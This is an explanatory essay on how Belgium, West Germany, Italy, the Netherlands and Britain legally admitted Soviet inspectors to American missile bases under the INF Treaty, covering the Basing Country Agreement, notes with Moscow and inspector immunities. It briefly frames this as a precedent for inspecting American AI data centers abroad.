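# How Five European Countries Admitted Soviet Inspectors under the INF Treaty, and What It Suggests for Inspecting American AI Clusters Abroad

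## Why did Soviet inspectors need the permission of five countries outside the treaty?

Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty in Washington on 8 December 1987, and it entered into force on 1 June 1988. It required the United States and the Soviet Union to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometers, along with the launchers, and gave each country the right to send inspectors to check that the other had done so. By May 1991 they had destroyed 2,692 missiles, 1,846 Soviet and 846 American, according to Richter's *Implementing the INF-Treaty*. The treaty lasted until 2 August 2019, when the United States withdrew after years of accusing Russia of violating it (Gassert, Geiger and Wentker, *The INF Treaty of 1987*, 2021).

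Only the United States and the Soviet Union were parties to the INF Treaty, but all the American missiles then deployed that the treaty covered were in allied countries in Western Europe. Belgium, West Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom each had at least one American missile base that Soviet inspectors would want to see, and the United States could not admit inspectors to those countries without their permission. An agreement that sent a rival's inspectors to American-owned AI data centers in third countries would face the same problem.

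### The missiles and the 1979 decision

The dispute began with the SS-20, a Soviet missile that entered service in 1977. It carried three nuclear warheads, moved by road and had a range of about 5,000 kilometers, so it could strike nearly all of Western Europe from inside the Soviet Union. In December 1979 NATO responded with the dual-track decision. The allies agreed to accept new American missiles on their territory and, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (2017), to support American efforts to negotiate limits on such missiles with Moscow.

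The new American missiles were the Pershing II and the BGM-109G. The Pershing II was a ballistic missile, which arcs up and falls on its target at great speed. The BGM-109G was a cruise missile, a small pilotless aircraft with a warhead. Richter gives their ranges as 1,800 to 2,500 kilometers, enough to reach important Soviet targets from Western Europe. Gassert and colleagues note that the Soviet Union and Western peace movements said the Pershing II would take five to eight minutes from launch to impact, while NATO's experts calculated 15 to 20.

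The White House's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty Message* (1988), which sent the treaty and a State Department report to the Senate, describes six years of talks. In November 1981 the United States proposed the "zero option", under which it would cancel its missile deployments if the Soviet Union scrapped all its intermediate-range missiles. Soviet negotiators walked out in November 1983, when the first American missiles arrived. They agreed in January 1985 to return and accepted the zero option in July 1987. By then the deal also covered shorter-range missiles (500 to 1,000 kilometers). Each side had to destroy these within 18 months and its intermediate-range missiles within three years.

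According to Richter, the Soviet Union wanted a multilateral treaty that would oblige West Germany to scrap its own Pershing IA missiles. The United States insisted on a treaty between two countries, to keep strategic questions under national control. West Germany removed the obstacle on 26 August 1987 by announcing that it would voluntarily dismantle its Pershing IAs once the superpowers had eliminated theirs. The treaty therefore remained between two countries, and the five European countries where Soviet inspections would take place had no obligations under it.

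### What the inspectors were to check

Each side gave the other a list of its missiles, launchers and sites as of 1 November 1987. Satellites could check some of this, but the missiles were mobile and could be kept in shelters and canisters. The treaty also allowed at least one Soviet missile that was easy to confuse with a banned one, because the first stage of the intercontinental SS-25 looked from the outside like that of the SS-20. Inspectors on the ground could open a shed and measure what was in it. The Soviet side had long resisted such inspections, but by July 1987, according to a negotiating history published by the Federation of American Scientists, a research and advocacy group, it had accepted in principle on-site inspection of missile stocks and facilities.

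Article XI of the treaty sets out the kinds of inspection. The full text is in the Arms Control Association's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (1987). The team sizes below come from the Federation of American Scientists' copy of the Inspection Protocol, the part of the treaty that governs how inspections run.

| Inspection | Paragraph of Article XI | Purpose | Period | Largest team |
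|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 3 | Check the first declared numbers at every listed base and most support facilities | 30 to 90 days after entry into force | 10 |
| Close-out | 4 | Confirm that a base or facility has shut down as declared | Within 60 days of the scheduled elimination | 10 |
| Short-notice | 5 | Count what is at an active site, or look for banned items at a former one | 13 years | 10 |
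| Continuous monitoring | 6 | Watch the gates of one missile plant on each side | Up to 13 years | 30 |
| Elimination | 7 and 8 | Watch the destruction of missiles and launchers, or confirm it afterwards | While elimination lasts | 20 |

The treaty required each party to inspect only the destruction process, under paragraph 7. It had the right to carry out the other inspections but didn't have to. The United States had insisted, for reasons of national security, that missile production plants be exempt from inspection. The only exceptions were two plants under continuous monitoring, at Votkinsk in Russia and Magna in Utah, so no site in Western Europe was continuously monitored. The inspections relevant to host countries were mostly the first three in the table. The British government expected baseline, short-notice and close-out inspections at two bases, Greenham Common and Molesworth (Hansard,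 1988).

The baseline inspections ran from 1 July to 29 August 1988, according to a history of the American inspection agency that is also in the Federation of American Scientists' collection. The history explains that inspectors had to check the exchanged data in person and confirm or correct it. All later counts started from those figures.

Each side could make 20 short-notice inspections a year for the first three years, 15 a year for the next five and 10 a year for the last five, for a total of 185. Article XI(5) barred either side from using more than half of its yearly quota in any one basing country, a limit that mattered a good deal to the hosts. In whole inspections, that meant at most 10, then 7, then 5 a year in each country, or 90 over the 13 years. The limit didn't cover the superpowers' own territory, so the Soviet Union could have used its entire quota in the United States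 but not in West Germany.

The last missiles were due for destruction by mid-1991, but short-notice inspections could continue until mid-2001, 13 years after the treaty took effect. The inspections ran this long because missiles could be brought back to an empty base. The hosts were therefore agreeing to admit Soviet officers for a decade after the weapons had gone.

### Where the American missiles stood

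Article II(15) of the treaty calls these hosts "basing countries" and defines them as any countries, other than the two parties, where the parties' missiles, launchers or associated support structures were located at any time after 1 November 1987. Missiles in transit do not count. Because the date was fixed, a country could not escape inspection by sending its missiles home before the treaty came into force. Seven countries met the definition: the five in the West, and East Germany and Czechoslovakia on the Soviet side.

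Richter lists where the American missiles were on that date. Intermediate-range missiles counted as "deployed" if they were inside a declared deployment area. The others were at storage, repair or similar facilities.

| Country | Deployed Pershing II | Deployed cruise missiles | Non-deployed missiles, all types | Missile operating bases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| West Germany | 120 | 62 | 12 | 4 |
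| United Kingdom | 0 | 119 | 0 | 2 |
| Italy | 0 | 108 | 0 | 1 |
| Belgium | 0 | 20 | 16 | 1 |
| Netherlands | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| United States | 0 | 0 | 402 | 0 |
| Total | 120 | 309 | 430 | 9 |

All 429 deployed missiles and all nine operating bases were in the basing countries. West Germany and Belgium also held 28 non-deployed missiles, which brought the total on allied soil to 457, a little over half of the 859 missiles the United States had to declare.

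The 429 stood in only four of the five countries. The treaty's inventory, in the Federation of American Scientists' *Memorandum of Understanding Regarding the Establishment of the Data Base*, shows no missiles, launchers or training equipment at Woensdrecht in the Netherlands, where the weapons had not yet arrived. But the Soviet Union had the right to make baseline inspections at every operating base on the list, including Woensdrecht, so it needed Dutch permission to confirm that the base was empty. This check was useful because a site declared empty is the obvious place to hide something if nobody may inspect it.

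Sources differ on a few of these numbers, but the differences don't change the distribution. Many accounts give 108 Pershing IIs in West Germany, which is the number meant to be ready for launch. The figure of 120 includes 12 spares, four at each of three bases. Richter notes that this higher American figure caused some concern inside the West German government in 1987. He also gives the number of deployed cruise missiles as 464, but that was the size of the NATO program, and only 309 had reached their bases when the treaty stopped it. He counts 170 non-deployed Pershing IAs, all in the United States, while the inventory lists 178.

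All 470 of the Soviet Union's deployed intermediate-range missiles were on Soviet territory. Of its 387 deployed shorter-range missiles, 107 were in East Germany and 39 in Czechoslovakia. So about one in six deployed Soviet missiles was in another country, while every deployed American missile was. American inspectors could therefore have done most of their work with only Moscow's permission, but Soviet inspectors with only Washington's permission could not have seen any deployed American missile on site.

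Without the five countries' permission, the United States could still have shipped everything home and let Soviet inspectors watch the destruction there. The inspectors could have counted what arrived, but they could not have checked on the ground what had stayed behind, whether the bases had really closed, or whether anything came back in 1995. Satellites would have helped show whether the bases had closed, and perhaps whether anything had come back. But the Soviet Union was opening well over a hundred of its own sites to American teams, and it probably would not have done so if its inspectors had been kept out of the nine bases that had prompted its complaint.

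### Why Washington could not give the permission itself

Article XI(2) gives each party the right to inspect "within the territories of basing countries". Soviet inspectors still needed those countries' permission, because the countries were not parties to the treaty and two states cannot give each other rights over a third state's territory.

Under Article 34 of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty creates neither obligations nor rights for a country outside it (a "third state") without that country's consent. Article 35 adds that a treaty provision imposes an obligation on a third state only if the parties intend it to and the third state expressly accepts the obligation in writing. The United States has signed the convention but never ratified it. That makes little difference here, because the rule requiring consent is older than the convention and states treat it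 as binding custom.

The United States could promise the Soviet Union access to the base at Florennes, in Belgium, and would be in breach if inspectors were not admitted. But Belgium was not a party, so it could turn away a Soviet aircraft without violating the INF Treaty.

The American missile bases remained the territory of the host countries, and a Soviet team had to cross much more of that territory to reach them. Belgium had let the Americans station missiles on its soil, but that permission did not cover Soviet inspectors. The inspectors needed visas, clearance for their aircraft, and passage through customs for their measuring equipment. The treaty also promised them immunity from arrest and prosecution, modeled on that of diplomats. A treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union did not bind Belgian courts or police, so only Belgium could guarantee that immunity there.

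The State Department took the same view. Its report in the White House message says that "the authorization of the Allies had to be obtained" for the United States to guarantee Soviet access, and describes their formal consent as the legal basis for the American commitment to Moscow.

The host countries had to consent in advance, for the whole 13 years, to visits whose dates they did not know, because approving each visit separately could have taken too long. In a short-notice inspection, the team named the site it would inspect only after landing, and the inspected side then had nine hours to get the team there. A government that considered each request on its merits could have used up those nine hours in a single meeting, and the delay would have given a cheating party time to move what it was hiding.

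The host countries could limit their consent to particular places. According to Hansard, the British minister David Mellor assured Parliament in December 1987 that only the American facilities at Greenham Common and Molesworth would be open to inspection. British bases unconnected to the treaty stayed closed.

The five governments gave their consent in a joint agreement with the United States, the Basing Country Agreement, and each was also to exchange diplomatic notes with Moscow. The INF Treaty refers to this consent only indirectly, in its Inspection Protocol, where each superpower "takes note of the assurances" from the other that the basing countries "have agreed" to inspections on their territories. The superpowers signed the protocol on 8 December 1987, but the five allies did not sign their agreement until 11 December, in Brussels.

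## How was that permission negotiated?

The five governments must have agreed to Soviet inspections, at least in substance, before they signed the Basing Country Agreement on 11 December 1987, because the superpowers' Inspection Protocol of 8 December already relied on their consent. Exactly when and how they agreed is less clear. In the report accompanying the White House's message to the Senate, the State Department wrote that it had consulted the five throughout and had negotiated their agreement "contemporaneously" with the treaty, but it gave no dates for the talks and named no demands or concessions.

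British ministers also gave few details. When a member of Parliament asked what part the Foreign Office had played in the arrangements for inspecting British bases, David Mellor replied, according to Hansard, that the United States and its allies had consulted closely on the whole treaty, "including the details of the verification regime". This suggests that the allies could comment on the inspection rules while the superpowers were still writing them, but it doesn't show that they changed any.

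There is far more evidence about the US–Soviet talks and the European arguments over which missiles to scrap, and these decided most of what the hosts would have to permit.

### Why the treaty had only two parties

The allies had wanted a two-party negotiation from the start. The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's *Overview of the INF Negotiations* (1988), a once-secret staff history prepared for the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, lists the guidelines NATO adopted in 1979. Washington was to negotiate limits on the longer-range missiles with Moscow alone. It was not to negotiate over allied weapons or any compensation for them, and any limits had to give both sides equal rights.

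Among allied weapons, Moscow most wanted to count those of Britain and France. It first proposed a ceiling of 300 missiles and aircraft for each side in and around Europe, with British and French nuclear forces included in the Western total. In October 1983 the Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov, offered to keep only about 140 SS-20 launchers in Europe, with 420 warheads, roughly the number the Soviet side attributed to Britain and France. The offer left no room for American missiles. Britain and France would have found it much harder to keep their arsenals out of the talks if they had joined them.

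Richter argues for a two-party treaty on the basis of who controlled the warheads. In peacetime, American or Soviet forces had sole custody of them, even those meant for allied missiles, and allied forces could not use them until the American or Soviet president authorized it.

Under the guideline on equal rights, if American teams could visit Soviet missile bases, Soviet teams could visit American ones on allied soil. The superpowers therefore could not fully verify the treaty without the allies, even though the allies had asked for one that left them out.

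### From the American draft to the final issues

Reagan and Gorbachev had provisionally agreed on the outline of a missile agreement at their Reykjavik summit in October 1986. *European NATO-Countries and the INF-Negotiations* (Zadra, 1989) lists its four elements: no intermediate-range missiles in Europe, no more than 100 warheads for each side elsewhere, a freeze on shorter-range missiles, and strict verification with on-site inspections. The summit failed because Gorbachev would not separate the agreement from the dispute over the Strategic Defense Initiative, Reagan's planned defense against ballistic missiles.

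Gorbachev dropped that condition on 28 February 1987. Four days later American negotiators in Geneva presented a draft treaty with a full verification regime, and on 27 April the Soviet delegation presented its own draft. By July the Soviet side had agreed in principle to allow inspections of missile stocks, exchange data, and let inspectors watch missiles being destroyed.

The amount of inspection the hosts would face depended partly on how many missiles the treaty allowed. If each side kept 100 warheads, inspectors would have to keep checking the permitted force, whereas under a complete ban any missile they found would be a violation. In May 1987 NATO's defense ministers said they preferred a worldwide ban partly because it would be easier to verify, and Chancellor Helmut Kohl of West Germany made the same argument in June.

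The limits on where inspectors could go also mattered greatly to the hosts. The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's history lists "suspect-site inspections" among the issues of the last stage of the talks. These would have covered undeclared sites where one side suspected a violation. The signed treaty allowed inspections only at specified locations, and Reagan told the Senate that the short-notice inspections would protect allied forces and intelligence facilities that the treaty didn't cover. Richter counts twelve listed American sites in Western Europe (nine operating bases and three support facilities). A right to inspect suspect sites could have exposed other allied installations too.

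On 18 September the superpowers announced that they would hold a summit to sign a treaty. They resolved their remaining differences over verification in November, according to Zadra, and the last round of talks ran until 6 December, two days before the signing. The same American history lists the basing-country agreements and the exchange of notes last among the final-stage issues. That order makes sense, because a host could hardly promise to clear a Soviet aircraft within a fixed time until the superpowers had settled how much warning the Soviet side had to give.

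### What the allies could still change

The allies followed the talks mainly through three NATO bodies. Defense ministers met in the Nuclear Planning Group and the Defence Planning Committee, and foreign ministers in the North Atlantic Council, the alliance's highest decision-making body. A NATO consultative group also followed the negotiations in Geneva. Zadra names West Germany, Britain and Italy as its European members, which would mean that Belgium and the Netherlands had to follow them from further away. The main meetings in his chronology are these:

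| Date | Meeting | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 21–22 October 1986 | Nuclear Planning Group, Gleneagles | The US defense secretary reported on the Reykjavik summit, and ministers approved Reagan's approach in principle |
| 4–5 December 1986 | Defence Planning Committee, Brussels | Ministers did not mention the zero option in their communiqué |
| 11–12 December 1986 | North Atlantic Council, Brussels | Ministers endorsed a ban on intermediate-range missiles in Europe |
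| 14–15 May 1987 | Nuclear Planning Group, Stavanger | Ministers preferred a worldwide ban but postponed an answer on shorter-range missiles |
| 11–12 June 1987 | North Atlantic Council, Reykjavik | Ministers accepted a worldwide ban on both classes |
| 25 November 1987 | Visit by George Shultz, Brussels | The US secretary of state told the allies that a treaty was close |
| 1–2 December 1987 | Defence Planning Committee, Brussels | Ministers gave the treaty their full support |
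| 11–12 December 1987 | North Atlantic Council, Brussels | Ministers welcomed the treaty, and the five hosts signed their agreement alongside the meeting |

Zadra believes that NATO had no direct influence, because the superpowers kept the negotiations strictly between themselves. That seems a little too strong for the spring of 1987. On 15 April Gorbachev offered to eliminate shorter-range missiles from Europe as well, and Shultz at first reacted favorably. The European allies, who had not agreed among themselves, held him back. The United States presented its own proposal only on 16 June, after the Council had met, and it covered the whole world instead of just Europe. So the allies delayed the American answer by two months and helped widen it.

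The host governments had much less room to negotiate by the end of the year. Zadra writes that the defense ministers who met in early December could only declare their support. A host could still in principle have refused to admit inspectors, but all five governments had publicly endorsed the treaty, and a refusal might have prevented the removal of the Soviet SS-20 missiles. The need for their consent probably gave them some leverage over the terms of the visits but very little over whether the visits would happen.

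Gassert and colleagues point out that neither superpower acted mainly to please its European allies, so the consultations are also not evidence of much generosity.

### The dispute over West Germany's missiles

Gorbachev's April offer caused the most trouble in Bonn, the West German capital. West Germany owned 72 Pershing IA missiles with a range of about 750 kilometers. They were under "dual-key" control, meaning that the missiles were German, the nuclear warheads were American, and neither country could use them without the other. Once the superpowers began to discuss scrapping their own missiles of that range, the German ones became an obvious exception.

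Kohl at first resisted a ban on shorter-range missiles, saying in May that he would rather the talks also cover weapons with ranges below 500 kilometers. On 4 June he told the West German parliament that he accepted a worldwide ban on both classes, but he still excluded West Germany's Pershing IAs. A week later, NATO's foreign ministers avoided mentioning the Pershing IAs. In late July the Soviet Union accepted the worldwide ban on condition that the agreement cover the Pershing IAs.

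Accounts differ on the final Soviet demand. Richter's suggests that Moscow was still asking for a multilateral treaty. The State Department told the Senate that, in the last months of the talks, Moscow had insisted on including the American warheads for the German missiles. The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's history also describes the issue as one of American warheads. These two official accounts date from within months of the talks, so they are probably more reliable on this point.

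The difference matters because the warheads belonged to the United States, so Moscow could demand their removal in a two-party treaty, without West Germany's signature. Washington refused, arguing that the treaty must not include or affect the weapons of third countries. Removing the warheads would have affected the German missiles by leaving them without a nuclear payload.

Kohl ended the dispute on 26 August 1987 with his conditional pledge to dismantle the missiles and a promise not to replace them with newer ones. The State Department called this a unilateral decision, "completely separate from the Treaty". Zadra writes that Bonn gave way under pressure from its allies, above all the United States. Both can be right, since the State Department was describing the legal position and Zadra the politics.

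The superpowers then fitted their own timetable around Kohl's condition that they scrap their missiles first:

1. They agreed to destroy their last intermediate-range missiles 15 days before the end of the treaty's three-year elimination period.
2. At that point they would have met Kohl's condition, and the German-American arrangement for the Pershing IAs would end.
3. The United States would take home the reentry vehicles, the parts of the missiles that carried the warheads, and destroy them under the treaty's rules.

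Moscow could therefore expect the German missiles to disappear without any West German obligation in the treaty. It accepted some risk, because Kohl's promise was a statement of policy. Richter notes that nobody verified the German missiles' destruction under the INF inspection system. Soviet inspectors would come to West Germany only to see American sites.

Kohl's pledge also made it easier for the five hosts to reach a common agreement. If West Germany had been a party to the treaty, it would have had to destroy its own missiles and probably admit Soviet inspectors to its own bases, so it could hardly have signed the same text as Belgium or Italy. With the Pershing IAs outside the treaty, all five were in the same position, as owners of the land on which American facilities stood.

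### What the five governments wanted

Zadra describes each government's position on the missile cuts in detail, but in his accounts of the five countries he mentions the inspections only when the governments sign the agreement and when the visits begin. The positions on the cuts are still useful because they show how much each government wanted the treaty that its consent to inspections would support.

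**West Germany** was anxious about losing the missiles. After the Reykjavik summit, Kohl objected that removing them would increase the Soviet bloc's advantage in conventional forces and weaken the American commitment to defend Western Europe. Zadra thinks Kohl later accepted the ban partly to avoid being isolated within the alliance.

**Britain** had similar doubts. The Reykjavik proposals alarmed Margaret Thatcher, who met the French president, François Mitterrand, three days after the summit and went to see Reagan in November. She wanted further talks on shorter-range missiles and had refused from the start to let the negotiations include Britain's nuclear weapons. On inspections, her government's known concern was to keep British bases closed to Soviet teams, as Mellor's assurance about Greenham Common and Molesworth shows.

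**Italy** supported a ban on intermediate-range missiles earlier. When its parliament approved the American missiles in 1979, it attached a "dissolving clause" that Zadra compares to an early zero option. In February 1987 Foreign Minister Giulio Andreotti told Soviet leaders that NATO accepted a ban on intermediate-range missiles in Europe, and asked for a reduction in shorter-range ones. Both superpowers also briefed the Italian government directly, and after the Reykjavik summit a Soviet deputy foreign minister arrived in Rome three days before the US defense secretary.

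**Belgium** was even keener. It had decided to accept its remaining 32 cruise missiles only if the Geneva talks clearly failed. Prime Minister Wilfried Martens favored the ban from the start and later supported cuts in missiles with ranges below 500 kilometers.

**The Netherlands** had the most to gain at home from a quick agreement. Despite strong public opposition, its government had agreed in 1985 to accept 48 cruise missiles by the end of 1988, and none had arrived. In November 1986, Dutch leaders urged the Soviet government to stop linking an agreement to Reagan's missile defense program. As an agreement came closer, Dutch politicians argued over whether to begin deployment. In December 1987, the Netherlands signed a second agreement, with the United States alone, about the missile base at Woensdrecht.

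What the five countries wanted from the inspection terms must mostly be inferred from the agreement they signed. The Tractatenblad's *Overeenkomst tussen de Verenigde Staten van Amerika en het Koninkrijk België* (1988), the official Dutch publication of the text, includes several protections for the hosts. For example, they kept the power to enforce their own laws except where they had agreed otherwise, and the United States could not accept treaty changes that directly affected them without their consent. All five would have valued these terms, so it is impossible to tell from the text alone who proposed them. The West German foreign ministry's published files for 1987 and 1988 and the US government's *Foreign Relations* series are the obvious places to look for drafts of the agreement.

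### Belgium's reasons for keeping its distance

On 14 June 1988, the Belgian government asked parliament to approve both the Basing Country Agreement and the notes Belgium had exchanged with Moscow. It explained its thinking in a memorandum attached to the bill, the Belgian Chamber of Representatives' *Wetsontwerp houdende goedkeuring van volgende Internationale Akten* (1988).

Belgium argued that the Soviet Union should go directly to the United States when it wanted to inspect sites in Belgium. The two superpowers had settled the inspection provisions between themselves, and the United States controlled both places that Soviet teams could inspect, the base at Florennes and a repair facility at Gosselies. As an interested third party, Belgium would make the inspections possible, but it did not want to be drawn into disputes over obligations that the superpowers owed each other.

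Under the arrangement that Belgium described, its job was to get the Soviet inspectors to the gate, and it did not have to judge what the treaty entitled them to see inside. If a Soviet team at Florennes had demanded to see a building and the Americans had refused, the complaint would have gone to Washington. If Belgium had instead promised Moscow access to everything the treaty covered, Moscow could have accused Belgium of breaking its word.

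The government added that it had worked out the two texts on this basis, in consultation with the allies concerned. This is the clearest available statement of the idea behind the arrangement, but it gives only the Belgian view, and ministers wrote it six months after the signing to win a parliamentary vote. The agreement itself supports their account, since it leaves the United States "fully responsible towards the Soviet Union" for American facilities in the host countries.

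Belgium accepted some uncertainty about how many short-notice inspections it would host. The government told parliament that it could not estimate the number because the yearly quotas covered all countries together.

### One agreement with Washington, separate notes with Moscow

The five countries gave their consent jointly to the United States, in a single agreement signed by Shultz and their five foreign ministers. Zadra calls it a memorandum of understanding, but its title is "Agreement". The only original is in the American government's archives. Each country exchanged notes with Moscow separately.

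The State Department explained why it needed the allies' consent, but not why it chose a joint document. With a joint document, American escorts and Soviet inspectors could follow nearly the same procedure in every country, and no host could hold out for better terms than its neighbors. But the agreement could take effect only after all six governments had approved it, so a delay in one parliament could have held up the other five countries.

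The Soviet Union was not a party to the Brussels agreement and could not rely on it against the hosts. In the notes, each host therefore confirmed directly to Moscow that it had agreed to the inspections, and Moscow confirmed that it would respect the host's laws. The notes did not create a second set of inspection rules or change the obligations between the superpowers. Belgium wanted to stay out of disputes, and the notes let it give Moscow a written assurance without becoming responsible for American compliance.

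The United States exchanged the same kind of notes with East Germany on 23 December 1987 and with Czechoslovakia on 5 January 1988 to cover American inspections in those countries.

The Western hosts moved at different speeds. On 16 December 1987 Mellor told Parliament that Britain still had to conclude its notes (Hansard). Another minister, Lord Trefgarne, later told the House of Lords that they were dated 21 December (Hansard, 1988). Belgium's notes followed on 19 February 1988, ten weeks after the signing in Brussels. The State Department's report to the Senate gives no dates for West Germany, Italy or the Netherlands. In January 1988 it described the exchanges with all five countries as still under way, although Britain had already completed its own.

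## Who owed what to whom under the agreements?

Every Soviet inspection in Western Europe rested on the INF Treaty, the Basing Country Agreement and the host's exchange of notes with Moscow. No single agreement covered all the governments involved in a visit, so what one government could demand depended on which other government it was dealing with.

| Agreement | Who could make the demand | Of whom | What it could demand |
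|---|---|---|---|
| INF Treaty | Soviet Union | United States | Access to the listed American sites, including those in the five host countries |
| INF Treaty | United States | Soviet Union | The same access to Soviet sites, and the removal of Soviet inspectors who broke the rules |
| Basing Country Agreement | United States | Each host | Visas, flight clearance, immunities and help in getting the team to the site |
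| Basing Country Agreement | Each host | United States | Notice of visits, action against unacceptable inspectors, and a say over changes to the rules |
| Exchange of notes | Soviet Union | The host concerned | The inspection rights set out in the Inspection Protocol |
| Exchange of notes | The host concerned | Soviet Union | Strict compliance with the protocol, and respect for the host's laws |

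### What the hosts took on

In Article I of the Basing Country Agreement, the hosts allowed inspections on their territory and agreed to "facilitate" American compliance with the treaty there. They had to issue visas, clear aircraft, speed equipment through customs and help the inspectors reach the site on time. The hosts' duties largely ended at the site's gate, as Belgium had wanted.

Article I(4) stated that the hosts accepted no duties and granted no rights under the INF Treaty or the Inspection Protocol except those they had expressly agreed to. Without this clause, Washington or Moscow might have argued that a host had accepted the whole protocol by accepting inspections that had to follow it. For example, the protocol required the inspected party to give inspectors meals, lodging, transport and medical care. In Belgium that duty fell on the United States. The United States paid for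 any meals or lodging it asked Belgium to provide, and the Soviet Union paid to fuel and service its own aircraft.

Article I(3) preserved each host's power to enforce its own laws on people entering the country and on activities inside it, except where the agreement provided otherwise. The exceptions were large, since inspectors had immunity from prosecution and their equipment was free of customs duties. But the protocol still required inspectors to obey local law and stay out of the host's internal affairs. An inspector who assaulted someone in Brussels would have broken Belgian law, although no Belgian court could have tried him unless Moscow agreed.

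### What Washington owed the hosts

Article I(5)(a) left the United States fully responsible to the Soviet Union for US facilities, as the INF Treaty already did. The clause was therefore more useful to the host countries than to the Soviet Union. If inspectors found an undeclared launcher at Florennes, the United States could not claim that Belgium shared the blame.

The hosts had no rights under the INF Treaty, so they could not use its procedures if a Soviet team misbehaved. In Article I(5)(b), the United States therefore promised to use its own treaty rights to protect their rights as host countries, on request and at any time. If a team at Greenham Common wanted to enter a building outside the boundary drawn in the treaty's documents, for example, Britain could ask the Americans to hold the team to that boundary, add a written objection to the inspection report and take the matter up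 with Moscow. But the United States did not have to stop the team from doing something the treaty allowed, even if Britain disliked it.

The United States also had to tell a host about each inspection in advance, tell it when the inspection was over and brief it afterwards if asked. A host could nominate one or more of the officials who escorted the team. According to Hansard, the British government regarded this as a right to be represented. The Inspection Protocol provides only that the escort "may include" people from the host country, but this still meant that Moscow could not object to their presence.

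These rights were not reciprocal. The protocol required inspectors to be citizens of the inspecting country, so no Belgian or Briton could join an American team in the Soviet Union.

Article VI(7) was the hosts' strongest protection against unexpected changes to the inspection terms. Without their express agreement, the United States could neither propose nor accept an amendment to Article XI of the treaty or to the Inspection Protocol that directly affected their rights, interests or obligations. The clause refers to "the Basing Countries" in the plural, so it isn't clear whether a change affecting only Italy needed the agreement of Italy alone or of all five.

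The veto also had a gap, because Article VI(7) mentions only amendments. The last paragraph of the Inspection Protocol, which the Tractatenblad prints in full, allowed the superpowers to agree on measures to improve the protocol's "viability and effectiveness" and said these were not amendments. On a literal reading, Washington could have accepted a new inspection procedure without asking the hosts. The hosts could have replied that under Article I(4) they owed nothing they had not specifically accepted. That reply would probably have been enough to block a procedure that required new work from them, but perhaps not a change in what inspectors did inside an American base.

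Article VII set the agreement's term at thirteen years from the day the INF Treaty took effect, the same period as the right to make short-notice inspections. The treaty itself had no end date, but the superpowers would have had to ask the hosts again to keep inspecting in Western Europe after mid-2001. The agreement had no withdrawal clause, so a host could not leave just by giving notice, even if its government changed.

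### Which inspectors a host could reject

The Soviet Union could put up to 200 people on its list of inspectors for these visits. The United States had to pass the names to the host countries immediately, and each host then had 15 days to object. Article IV(1) allowed an objection only if the person had committed a crime in the host country or the United States, been sentenced for a crime, or been expelled by either country.

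A host could not reject an inspector merely because it suspected him of working for Soviet intelligence. Hosts probably did suspect some inspectors, but a general right to refuse suspected spies would have let any host delay the inspections by objecting to name after name.

The grounds for objection match those on which the Inspection Protocol let the United States have an inspector removed from the Soviet list, so the United States had promised to block only people it had the right to block. Anyone removed from the list could not inspect anywhere, so an objection from the Netherlands would also have kept an inspector out of Italy and the United States.

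One American copy of the agreement makes this right look much weaker than it was. The US Department of Defense's web copy, *Agreement among the United States of America and the Kingdom of Belgium* (1997), is dated December 1997, ten years too late, and omits the last sentence of Article IV(1). That sentence, which appears in the Dutch text and in the British one, the Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Agreement among the United States of America and the Kingdom of Belgium* (1991), requires the United States to use its right under the protocol to stop the person from serving. Without it, a host could complain about an inspector, but the United States would not have to act.

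The hosts' deadlines were five days shorter than those of the United States. A host had 15 days to object to an inspector, while the United States had 20 to answer the Soviet Union. A host had 25 days to issue visas, while the United States had 30 to make sure that the inspectors received them. The gaps were evidently meant to ensure that the United States could meet its deadlines if the hosts met theirs.

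A host could also act against an inspector who was already on the list. If it decided that he had broken the rules on its territory, it could notify Washington under Article VI(4), and Washington had to tell Moscow that he was disqualified. The wording gives the United States no power to overrule the host. The protocol then required Moscow to remove him from the list immediately and, if he was still in the country, to withdraw him. If Moscow refused, Article IV(4) allowed the host to stop recognizing his immunity. Diplomatic law gives a host a similar remedy when a government will not recall a diplomat the host has declared unwelcome.

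### What the immunity covered

A one-page annex to the Basing Country Agreement sets out the immunities of inspectors and aircrew. It borrows from the 1961 Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations, the treaty that protects embassies and their staff.

The host could not arrest or detain an inspector, search his papers or board the team's aircraft without permission. Its courts could not try him for a crime, make him give evidence or hear most civil claims against him. The exceptions in the 1961 convention concern private matters such as land, inheritance and outside business, and the annex forbade inspectors to do business for profit anyway. Inspectors could bring in personal belongings duty-free, unless the law prohibited the items or quarantine rules controlled them.

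This protection lasted from the team's arrival at the point of entry until its departure. After that, an inspector kept his immunity only for what he had done as part of his job. Only the Soviet Union could waive immunity from the courts, and it had to do so expressly.

The Inspection Protocol has its own annex on immunities, which bound the superpowers but not the hosts. It contains three provisions that the hosts' annex lacks. Two covered inspectors who lived beside a missile plant, protecting their homes and offices and exempting them from taxes, but the host countries had no such inspectors. The third required the superpowers to consult if either believed that inspectors had abused their immunity. Hosts had no part in those consultations, so a host with a complaint would have had to ask Washington to raise it.

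A Soviet inspector thus had nearly the same personal protection as a diplomat, but only for a visit of a few days, and an American escort controlled where he went. That seems a fair arrangement for the hosts. Without immunity, a host's police could have stopped an inspection by arresting the team leader, and Moscow would probably not have sent officers to West Germany.

### What the notes with Moscow added

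The British notes of 21 December 1987 are in the Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Exchange of Notes between the Government of the United Kingdom* (1991). The Belgian notes followed two months later, and their clauses are almost the same. According to East Germany's law gazette, the *Gesetzblatt der DDR* (1990), West Germany exchanged its notes on 4 May 1988, less than a month before the treaty took effect.

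Belgium's foreign ministry told the Soviet embassy that the United States had informed Belgium of the inspection arrangements, and that Belgium fully supported them and had agreed to inspections on its territory. It offered to grant the Soviet government, its inspectors and its aircrew the inspection rights in the protocol once Moscow promised that they would strictly comply with the protocol's terms on Belgian soil and in Belgian airspace. Belgian law would continue to apply except where the protocol expressly provided otherwise.

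The embassy replied the same day. It repeated the whole Belgian note, gave the promise and agreed that the two notes together formed an agreement. Like the Basing Country Agreement, this agreement ran for thirteen years from the day the treaty took effect.

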